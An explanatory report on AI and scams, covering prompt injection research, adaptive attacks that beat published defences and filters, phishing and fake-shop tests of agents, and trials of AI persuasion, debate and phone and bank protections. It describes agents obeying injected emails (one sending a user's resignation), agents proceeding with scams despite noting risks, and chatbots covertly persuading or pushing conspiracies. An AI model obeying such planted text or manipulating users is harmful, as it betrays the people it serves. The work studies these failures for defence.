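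Someone who wants to deceive can get around both methods. A scammer can choose a generator that adds no marks, or run an open model on their own computer and remove the part that adds them. Three of the seven video generators in the DF26 test were open models. A missing mark also proves nothing, since most genuine photographs have none. Even a valid record can mislead, because a camera that signs its photographs will also sign one of a screen showing a fake. Like the device attestation that some websites use in place of CAPTCHAs, the record verifies only the equipment, not the intentions of the person using it.

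Signed records are more useful to honest senders. If a bank or news agency signed everything it published, an assistant could confirm that its videos were genuine and warn about unsigned videos in its name, without needing the scammer's cooperation.

### Labelling law

Several governments now require labels. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties start in August 2026, but providers have a few more months to begin marking the output of systems that were already on the market.

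California's AI Transparency Act takes effect in August 2026 and covers providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that checks for them. The law doesn't cover text, which most scam emails rely on. Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on much generated content and hidden labels in the files.

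Few fraudsters will label AI-generated content because a law requires it, since they already break more serious laws. The rules can still catch people who carelessly use a mainstream product and don't know about its hidden mark. They would help defenders more if genuine items carried signed records too. Once nearly every genuine photograph and bank video had one, an assistant could treat a missing record as suspicious, but while most genuine files lack one, doing so would flag nearly everything its user receives.

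## Tests of assistants that attackers try to fool

A personal agent can act on a message that its user never reads, so an attacker may have to deceive only the agent. The attacker can send it the same fake invoice they would send a person, or use prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the agent reads.

### Why prompt injection works

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why prompt injection works in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Suppose a recruiter's program asks a language model to score job applications, and a candidate has hidden a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him. The model may follow that instruction because it receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next.

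Databases have a similar flaw, called SQL injection, which lets an attacker run a command on the database by typing it into a web form. Programmers can prevent this by making the database treat form entries as data. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equally complete fix, since nothing inside them separates instructions from data. He advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed, and to avoid language models where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

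OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the agent in the company's Atlas web browser. It calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams against people. OpenAI had trained an AI attacker by rewarding it for successful attacks. In one attack, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks the AI attacker had found.

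### Known attacks and persistent attackers

Developers often test a defence on a collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested twelve published defences using programs that repeatedly revised their attacks based on the system's responses, with plenty of computing power. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks beat most of the defences over 90% of the time.

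Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist past attacks, the success rate rose from 2% for known attacks to 96% for adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues also tested four filters that look for injected instructions. Attacks got past three more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of these attacks looked like ordinary office procedure, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also flag much legitimate text.

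These attackers had advantages that a scammer might lack, such as seeing a filter's score for each draft. The results are strong evidence that a determined attacker can beat the defences, but not that most scammers will make the effort. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Better AI models make better attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested defending models against increasingly capable attacking models, and the defenders resisted fewer attacks as the attackers improved. Against the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a resistance rate of only 1%. This comes close to a direct test of whether defence falls behind as AI improves, but each defender stayed the same while the attackers got better, and in practice developers improve the defenders too.

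### Rates that the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish prompt injection success rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. Articles in VentureBeat and The Decoder, including The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, give figures for successive Claude models, some from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures from August 2026.

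| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding task | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
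| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in material the agent reads | average per attempt | 3.77% |

The tests differ, so readers can't use the table to rank the two companies' models. It does show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests some test cases were much harder to break than others.

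The two rows from Gray Swan's general test show clear progress, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls the model the company's most robust yet on that test. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, though with so few scenarios its true failure rate could still be 2%. An attacker who finds a new method may also do much better than those in the test.

### Lying to an email agent

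An attacker doesn't have to inject instructions, since he can simply lie to the agent. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, had 11 language models decide whether to follow the link in each of 2,000 emails, half of them phishing. He varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, let through under 1% of the phishing with one prompt and 97% with another. These are the averages for all 11 models:

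| System prompt | Phishing let through | Honest mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Bare description of the task | 43% | 23% |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

Litvak then tried to improve the prompt by telling the models to check whether an email's sender domain matched the domain it linked to, since the two often differ in phishing emails. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked 3.8% of the legitimate ones. At that rate, it would still block nearly four of the woman's legitimate messages a day.

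The new prompt was also easy to exploit, because an attacker can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both the sender's address and the link. GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of the 73 phishing emails that did this, and eight of the 11 models lost at least 26 percentage points. Of the models' explanations for accepting such emails, 98% cited the matching domains. With the bare prompt, the models had caught more of these emails than of the others, so the narrow instruction had made them worse at judging these emails. The new prompt also failed on a common kind of legitimate email, one that links to another domain, such as a shared document. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of the 100 that Litvak tested.

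Another prompt allowed the models to block an email with matching domains if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini's catch rate on the 73 emails rose to 76.7%, and it blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail, but Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6% of legitimate mail with the same prompt. Litvak concludes that the models lacked facts rather than instructions, since an email's text doesn't show how old a domain is. His emails were mostly artificial and his models are now old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current products. But the models' sensitivity to the prompt's wording is a reason to test the finished assistant and not just the model inside it.

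*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested newer models against an attacker that learned from its failures. Six email agents caught every phishing email from old public collections. An AI system then repeatedly revised its instructions for writing phishing emails according to how each agent responded. Four of the agents did much worse on the resulting emails, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash held up. The team also wrote one general set of instructions and tested the resulting emails on nine other agents. Four of those caught under 10% of the emails and complied with them, for example by clicking the link or supplying information, more than 45% of the time.

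The emails that worked best seemed to continue an existing task, such as a colleague asking for one last detail before a project goes live. When the team used authority and urgency instead, the two agents they tested caught every email. People who look for pressure in a message would also miss the emails that seem to continue a task. Each rate seems to come from only about a dozen phishing emails, so small differences between agents mean little.

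### Fake shops, and the gap between knowing and acting

Agents that shop and book for their users also encounter ordinary fraud on the web. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones on their own computers. They gave six agents tasks such as paying for a rental, and made sure a warning sign appeared before the last step. The agents completed nearly all the tasks on legitimate sites, but went through with 11% to 35% of the scams, depending on the model. They went through with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

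The same models were much better at judging the sites than at avoiding them. When the researchers asked whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scams, but during the tasks they stopped and warned the user only 75% of the time. They recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them earlier. In 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner and then paid it, although the site said the deposit would not count towards the rent. Agents that expressed concern usually gave the user's request as their reason for continuing.

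Deception fell by 24 percentage points when the request included a sentence saying that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying. That sentence also reduced completed tasks on legitimate sites by three points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. The researchers added the warning sign themselves on about half of the scam sites, so real scams may be harder to spot. Most of the models were their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, and no people took the test for comparison.

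The results favour an assistant that only warns, since recognising a scam is the part agents do well. Such an assistant also does less damage when fooled, because an attacker can only make it stay silent or raise a false alarm. The woman would then be about as exposed as she was without it, unless she had come to treat its silence as approval. An assistant that can make payments might send the £1,800 itself. But a warning saves her no work, and it protects her only if she heeds it.

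### What the defences cost

The surest defence is to limit what the assistant can do. David C recommends a rule that some developers have proposed: while a model processes text from an outsider, it should have only the outsider's privileges. The Record reports that one of these developers admitted their proposal would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Applied strictly, the rule would stop the woman's assistant from opening her brother's calendar, which exposes the scam, while it read the message from an unknown number. A designer could let one program extract the claim that the brother is abroad and have another, which never sees the message, check the calendar, but this would work only for claims the designer had anticipated.

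OpenAI suggests milder limits, such as keeping the agent logged out of websites and giving it narrow tasks. Neither suits a defensive assistant well, because it has to read everything and needs access to the user's accounts.

Even an assistant with few powers can make mistakes if its evidence is false. IEEE Security & Privacy's *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers may add to or change the personal data an assistant relies on. For example, a scammer could send a calendar invitation that makes the brother's trip look real. The article proposes keeping personal data in a separate store, where its owner can see and correct what the AI uses.

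Marking untrusted text costs little in usefulness and makes attacks harder, but Nasr and colleagues showed that persistent attackers get past it.

Asking the user before an important action takes time and attention. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* (2026), a third-party summary, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.98 for asking before financial actions. If that means it asks 98% of the time, one payment in 50 would go through without a question. Users may also stop paying attention to the questions, as people do with alarms. Asking helps most when the question shows what has changed, such as a new payee or an unexpected fee, because agents in the ScamWorld test often took the original request as permission for such changes.

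A second model can check the first. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that a small checking model may miss a disguised instruction that the main model can decode, while an equally strong one makes every request slower and more expensive. Nasr and colleagues still got attacks past several filters used together. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) is more optimistic about comparing different models' answers, since attackers can't easily control when the models disagree. A checker that reads only an agent's messages can also miss its concerns. In 164 of the 220 ScamWorld cases where an agent noted a risk and went ahead anyway, the concern appeared in its private reasoning but not in its messages.

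Ordinary program code has done better than models that guard themselves. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A simple program that checked each reply before sending it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A program can search a reply for a known secret, but it has no list of every possible lie to search for. It can still enforce a fixed rule on what the agent does, such as the invented town's one-day hold on payments to unfamiliar accounts.

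### One deception and many users

Copies of the same assistant share its weaknesses, so a message that fools a scammer's copy may fool other people's too. Even an unreliable trick could do great damage, because one that worked on 3% of attempts would fool about 30,000 of a million assistants. An attack might not work on every copy, because a model's responses vary and users' messages and settings differ.

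Using different models helps only to a limited extent. When Tan and colleagues tested phishing emails developed against one model on the others, the results depended more on the model receiving the emails than on the model they were developed against. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email in all six sets, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus often failed. Weak models therefore tend to miss the same deceptions, and a strong one may catch them all. In the test with hidden secrets, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer to do so. But Litvak's results ranged from under 1% to 97% with a single model, so two products built on the same model needn't fail together.

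When many assistants use the same model, its maker can also fix them all at once. OpenAI sent its retrained agent to all Atlas users, whereas a person who learns to recognise a scam protects few others. The damage depends on how many agents act before the maker notices the attack and fixes the model. Agents can read a message within seconds of receiving it, so a delay on payments would give the maker time to respond.

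## Experiments in which people get help from AI

When an assistant only warns its user, the outcome depends on what the user does next, so testing the assistant alone can't show how many people it would protect. Researchers can measure this by giving AI help to some people and not to others. Few such trials use actual scams. Most use videos, headlines, quiz questions, conspiracy theories or politics, so they provide only indirect evidence about scams.

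### How well people do alone

In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) had 30 people sort 146 emails to staff of an invented company into phishing and legitimate mail. Participants correctly identified 74.7% of the phishing emails and 88.8% of the legitimate ones. They had just completed a short lesson on nine warning signs, so people without one might do worse. Their average confidence was 80 out of 100 when they were right and 70 when they were wrong, so it was a weak guide to whether they were right.

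The researchers counted six common signs in each email, such as a link, urgent language or a sender outside the company. Each extra sign raised the odds that people would recognise a phishing email by about 46%, but cut the odds that they would accept a legitimate one by about 32%. People therefore did worst on phishing emails without the usual signs, and AI-written spear phishing can easily avoid them.

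Almost half of these emails were phishing. If the woman with 100 messages a day judged her own mail at the same rates, she would catch 27 of her 36 or 37 scams a year and wrongly suspect about 4,080 honest messages. Nobody would keep that up, so in daily life people probably suspect far fewer messages of both kinds. The low-prevalence effect may make them miss still more scams.

People do even worse with fake media. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56%, with a margin of error that included the 50% expected from guessing. With help, such as training or a program's verdict, the average rose to about 65%. *Can AI persuade us?*, by Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, reports that people who know AI systems well aren't consistently better at recognising what those systems produce.

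### Advice that is sometimes wrong

*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022) is the largest trial of advice about fake media. Groh and colleagues showed real and fake videos to 15,016 people. People alone were about as accurate as the leading detector of the time, but they made different mistakes. People who saw the detector's verdict did better than either people or the detector alone, but a wrong verdict often made them less accurate. Both detectors and fakes have changed a great deal since then.

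DeVerna and colleagues found no such gain in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024). They showed people political headlines, some with a fact-check by ChatGPT. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true from false, while fact-checks by humans did. This was partly because ChatGPT wrongly called some true headlines false, and people then believed those headlines less. When it was unsure about a false headline, people believed the headline more. If the woman's assistant told her that it couldn't tell whether her brother's message was genuine, she might be mildly reassured.

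In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of much worse advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. The questions were tricky enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

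When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. When the researchers didn't reveal it, the wrong chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, which Jones and colleagues treat as equally persuasive. People trusted the chatbot at first and stopped only when they saw it make mistakes. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

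Users of a defensive assistant rarely get this kind of feedback. Someone who deletes a flagged message usually doesn't find out whether it was a scam. The assistant could supply some feedback itself, for example by telling the woman that the letting agency has confirmed that the landlord the assistant warned her about is genuine. An assistant that is always wrong is an extreme case, but an attacker who controls an assistant through prompt injection could make it wrong about nearly all the messages that matter.

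Users may not notice how much they rely on advice. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 86% of the participants in an Anthropic study followed advice from Claude, and only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decision.

Asking the assistant whether it is sure may not help either. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The more they challenged its recommendation, the harder it argued, at first with more statistics and later with apologies and flattery. GPT-4 is old and newer models may back down more readily, but checking outside the conversation avoids the problem, as ringing the brother would.

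Accurate advice can also serve someone other than the person receiving it. *Loyal Agents* warned of this, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured it. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a real book to receive. When a chatbot tried to persuade them to pick sponsored titles, 61% picked one and 18% detected the persuasion. When the chatbot also concealed its aim, fewer than 10% detected the persuasion, and the rest could not correct for it.

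### Talking people out of a belief, and into one

A victim of a slow investment fraud has trusted the fraudster for weeks, so an assistant has to change her mind, not just flag a message. The best evidence that AI can do this concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with a version of GPT-4 that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that Costello's team partly credited this drop to the model's knowledge of obscure versions of the theories, which most human opponents would not know.

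Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, examined the published conversations for the limits of this success. The people most invested in a conspiracy theory often resisted, and some dismissed the chatbot as naive for trusting official sources. Someone taken in by a romance or investment scam may dismiss an AI assistant in the same way. Wardle and colleagues also criticize most research of this kind for measuring only short-term changes in what people say in surveys.

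The same method can make beliefs less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI model. The model argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale of 0 to 100.

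| Model | AI argued against the theory | AI argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o as sold | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

The AI was not consistently more persuasive on average when it argued for the truth, though it produced more of the very large changes in belief. With the first model in the table, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. People also rated the misleading version of that model as more informative and less adversarial. GPT-5.2 was an exception among the newer models. It mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points.

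Telling the model to be accurate reduced the harm by about two-thirds, but a scammer wouldn't give that instruction and can choose a model that lies readily. A program that checked each statement wouldn't catch everything either, because GPT-4o could mislead people without lying, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

More encouragingly, the effect was easy to reverse. After the first version of the experiment, the researchers told the misled participants that the AI had deceived them, and a second AI conversation corrected each false claim. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the experiment. An assistant that follows a fraudster's conversation with its user could attempt the same correction. But it would be at a disadvantage, because the researchers knew that the first AI had lied and corrected its claims within minutes, before anyone had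 lost money or become attached to a stranger.

### AI against expert persuaders

An assistant that argues with a scammer may now face AI that persuades better than skilled people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research.

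| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching consisted of about eight hours with a tool that let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. It narrowed the AI's lead only slightly. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write some 50 words, while the AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

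Slowing the AI down cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. The total number of claims predicted how much people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

This suggests that an assistant could be better than its user at checking claims as fast as a persuader makes them, and that forcing a pause could help. However, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed only the persuader and didn't test whether people resist persuasion better when they have more time to think.

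A fourth study comes closer to the conditions of fraud because it involved real money. People could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after talking to either an AI model or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than sending £1,800, so the study shows that AI can change what people do with money, but it doesn't show how much they would risk.

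Five to ten months later, the effects on opinion had mostly worn off. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. This fading protects voters more than scam victims, because a scammer only has to keep a victim persuaded until the payment goes through.

### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

People in these studies knew they were about to discuss a particular proposal. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested slower and more hidden influence on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of these also had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open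 conversation by 21.

The experiment is strong evidence that occasional nudges in ordinary chats do little, and it covers a much longer period than most. But a fraudster can bring up the investment every day without waiting for the victim to mention it. A slow fraud combines the long contact of the covert chatbot with the concentrated argument of the open conversation. For ethical reasons, nobody has tested that combination on people.

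Researchers disagree about how much the laboratory results matter outside the lab. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI's advantage carried over, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it with visible results, and he sees no sign of such results. One explanation is that people can ignore a chatbot that tries to change their politics, whereas the participants in these trials had agreed to talk. That explanation is less reassuring about scams, because a scammer can write to a million people and pursue only those who answer.

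### Warnings and opposing AIs

Few trials have tested AI models that flag or rebut a persuader in front of real people. There is more evidence about fixed warnings, which work only if they give people new information. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any notice, the chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no difference, since nearly everyone had already realised this. When the notice also revealed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and quoted its instructions, the effect halved to 6.3 points.

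An assistant may be able to warn people effectively without quoting the scammer's instructions, which it wouldn't have. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a general warning that AI models can have motives beyond providing accurate information and may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning cut the AI's persuasive effect by 46%. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no significant difference.

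Both experiments concerned disputed political questions and measured opinions straight after one conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people might get used to such a warning, as they do to alarms. Neither team tested whether a warning also makes people resist an honest adviser. If it does, a permanent warning could leave a scam victim as sceptical of the bank employee who rings to stop the payment as of the scammer.

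A live second opinion could adapt to what the persuader says. Chandler, in *TruthBot*, ran a second model alongside one that was misleading a simulated user with selective evidence. The second model presented the strongest evidence on all sides and showed where experts agreed. It reduced the misleading model's effect by between 30% and 71% in five of six set-ups, and reversed it in the sixth. It helped most on topics with a clear scientific consensus, such as vaccines, and in one set-up it barely helped with claims about the health effects of 5G phone masts. The main weakness is that no people took part in the 18,000 conversations; another AI model played the user and reported how its beliefs had changed.

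Chandler also had a model compare the two sets of answers and guess whether the first adviser was manipulative. The model caught at least 94% of the manipulative conversations in every set-up. But it wrongly accused over 75% of the helpful advisers in the worst set-up and, judging by its precision, about 8% in the most accurate one. Half the advisers in the test were manipulative. If only 1 in 1,000 were, about 99% of the accusations would be wrong even in the most accurate set-up.

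Researchers developed debate to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, and they have tested it with human judges. Two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about little-known technologies and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. The share of judges who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When judges instead questioned a single AI model that argued for one statement, the share was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

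The lone model argued for the false statement in half of its assignments, so it could be expected to mislead people about as often as it helped them. A scam victim is worse off because she hears only the scammer, who always argues for the false side. The debate results suggest that adding an opponent would help her. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people judge disputed factual claims, using an older model, GPT-4o. But 57.6% accuracy isn't far above guessing, so many people would still side with the scammer.

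Carro and colleagues got the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%, by combining several people's votes and weighting some more heavily. An assistant could apply this by suggesting that its user consult a relative before paying. Letting a weaker AI model decide worked less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%.

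In most of these trials, the persuaders could not respond to the defence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately kept their chatbot from knowing which notice people had seen. A scammer who knows that victims have assistants can tell the victims to expect a warning and explain it away as a software fault or the bank's attempt to hold on to their money. The debates are a closer model of a contest because each side answered the other's arguments. But the debaters kept to a fixed format and learned nothing from one judge to the next, while a scammer can reuse whatever excuse worked on the last victim.

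### Skill or dependence

Whether help makes people better at judging for themselves matters most when the assistant fails. Suppose an assistant catches 95% of scams and its user, like the people in the NEST-Phish study, recognises 75% of them alone. If she trusts every message the assistant doesn't flag, she misses 5% of scams. If she keeps checking for herself and her errors are independent of the assistant's, she misses a quarter of those, or 1.25%. If scammers then switch to a new method and the assistant's catch rate drops to 60%, the user who relies on it misses 40%, more than the 25% she would miss without an assistant. The user who still checks misses 10%.

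These figures overstate how well a user who checks messages herself would do, because she would also suspect many honest ones, and a new method that fools the assistant may fool her too. They still show that an assistant can leave its user worse off than before she had it if she stops checking and doesn't notice that the assistant has gone out of date. The trials by Jones and colleagues suggest that, without feedback, she might well not notice.

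Some training builds resistance, at least for a while. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people play the part of a language model being trained. The lesson cut the odds that an AI model would persuade them by 42%, which would reduce a success rate of 50% to about 37%. The result is barely statistically significant, but it is more hopeful than that of the phishing training in the experiment with 14,000 employees.

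Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade than other people, while those who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. This doesn't establish whether using AI builds skill, because sceptical people may use it differently. A direct test would give one group an assistant for several months, take it away, and then compare how well its members and people who never had one recognise new scams. None of the trials of AI advice described here did this. Another useful trial would compare an assistant that gives only a verdict with one that asks users for their own judgement first and later tells them how the case turned out.

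## Scam protection in use and what has happened to losses

Few trials of AI advice involve real scams, but millions of people already get scam warnings from their phones and banks, and official bodies publish figures on how much people lose. The companies mostly count the calls and messages they block. Loss figures are a closer measure of harm, but they combine the effects of all defences with those of changes in crime.

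### Warnings on phones

On newer Pixel phones, Google's Scam Detection uses a language model running on the phone to monitor calls from unknown numbers. It sounds an alert if the conversation resembles a scam, for example when a supposed bank employee demands an urgent transfer. Google says the audio never leaves the phone. The call feature is off by default, and it beeps to let the other person know it is on. This also alerts scammers, who can then choose their words carefully. In Google Messages, a similar model looks for text conversations that begin harmlessly and turn into scams.

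Android also warns people who open a participating bank's app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller. It offers to end the call and makes them wait 30 seconds before they can continue. Google said in 2025 that thousands of people in a British pilot had ended such calls. The warning doesn't depend on what the caller says, so being more persuasive doesn't help a caller avoid it.

Apple's iPhones can ask unknown callers for their name and reason for calling, then show the answer before the phone rings. This stops callers who don't want to answer, but a scammer posing as the woman's brother could give his name. In South Korea, Samsung's phones check calls for signs of voice phishing and give a stronger warning as the signs accumulate. The model they use was trained on recordings of real fraud calls and runs on the phone.

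Google says Android blocks over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That count doesn't measure how many scams Google misses, how many of the blocked items were legitimate, or how many people would have paid. Google also published a YouGov survey in which Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report receiving no scam texts in the past week. The survey compares two groups, but Android and iPhone users may attract different scams, and a scam text does no harm if the recipient ignores it.

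Phone warnings also miss much of the fraud. Americans reported losing more to scams that began on social media than to those that began through any other channel, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. Those losses were eight times as high in 2025 as in 2020, according to *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

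British figures for the first half of 2026 are more favourable to call warnings. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that, among scams in which victims made the payment themselves, 58% of cases started on online platforms and only 16% on telephone networks, but each group accounted for 33% of the money lost. The average telephone case therefore cost more than three times as much as the average online one, so a warning that reaches only the telephone cases could still prevent a large share of the losses.

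### Checkers that people consult

Other tools check for scams mainly when the user asks. Singapore's government app, ScamShield, lets people submit a suspicious message, link or phone number and tells them whether it is likely to be a scam. It can also block calls from numbers that the police have linked to scams. In Taiwan, people can forward a message to Cofacts, a chatbot on the messaging service LINE, which searches for replies that volunteer fact-checkers have already written. Cofacts works well for rumours and scams that circulate widely, but it is unlikely to have a reply to a message that a scammer wrote for one person.

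The scam detector in ChatGPT and Claude also works only when the user asks it to check a message, and Tom's Guide suggests ten prompts for scanning emails and texts with it. The check runs on the AI company's computers, so the user has to send the message to the company. It can help people who already have doubts, but an investor who trusts a stranger after weeks of friendly conversation sees no reason to ask.

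### What banks check

Even the most convincing scam needs a payment, which banks can see. British banks say they prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association. Fraud is unauthorised when a criminal makes the payment without the account holder's permission. The estimate may be too high if banks count repeated attempts to steal the same money.

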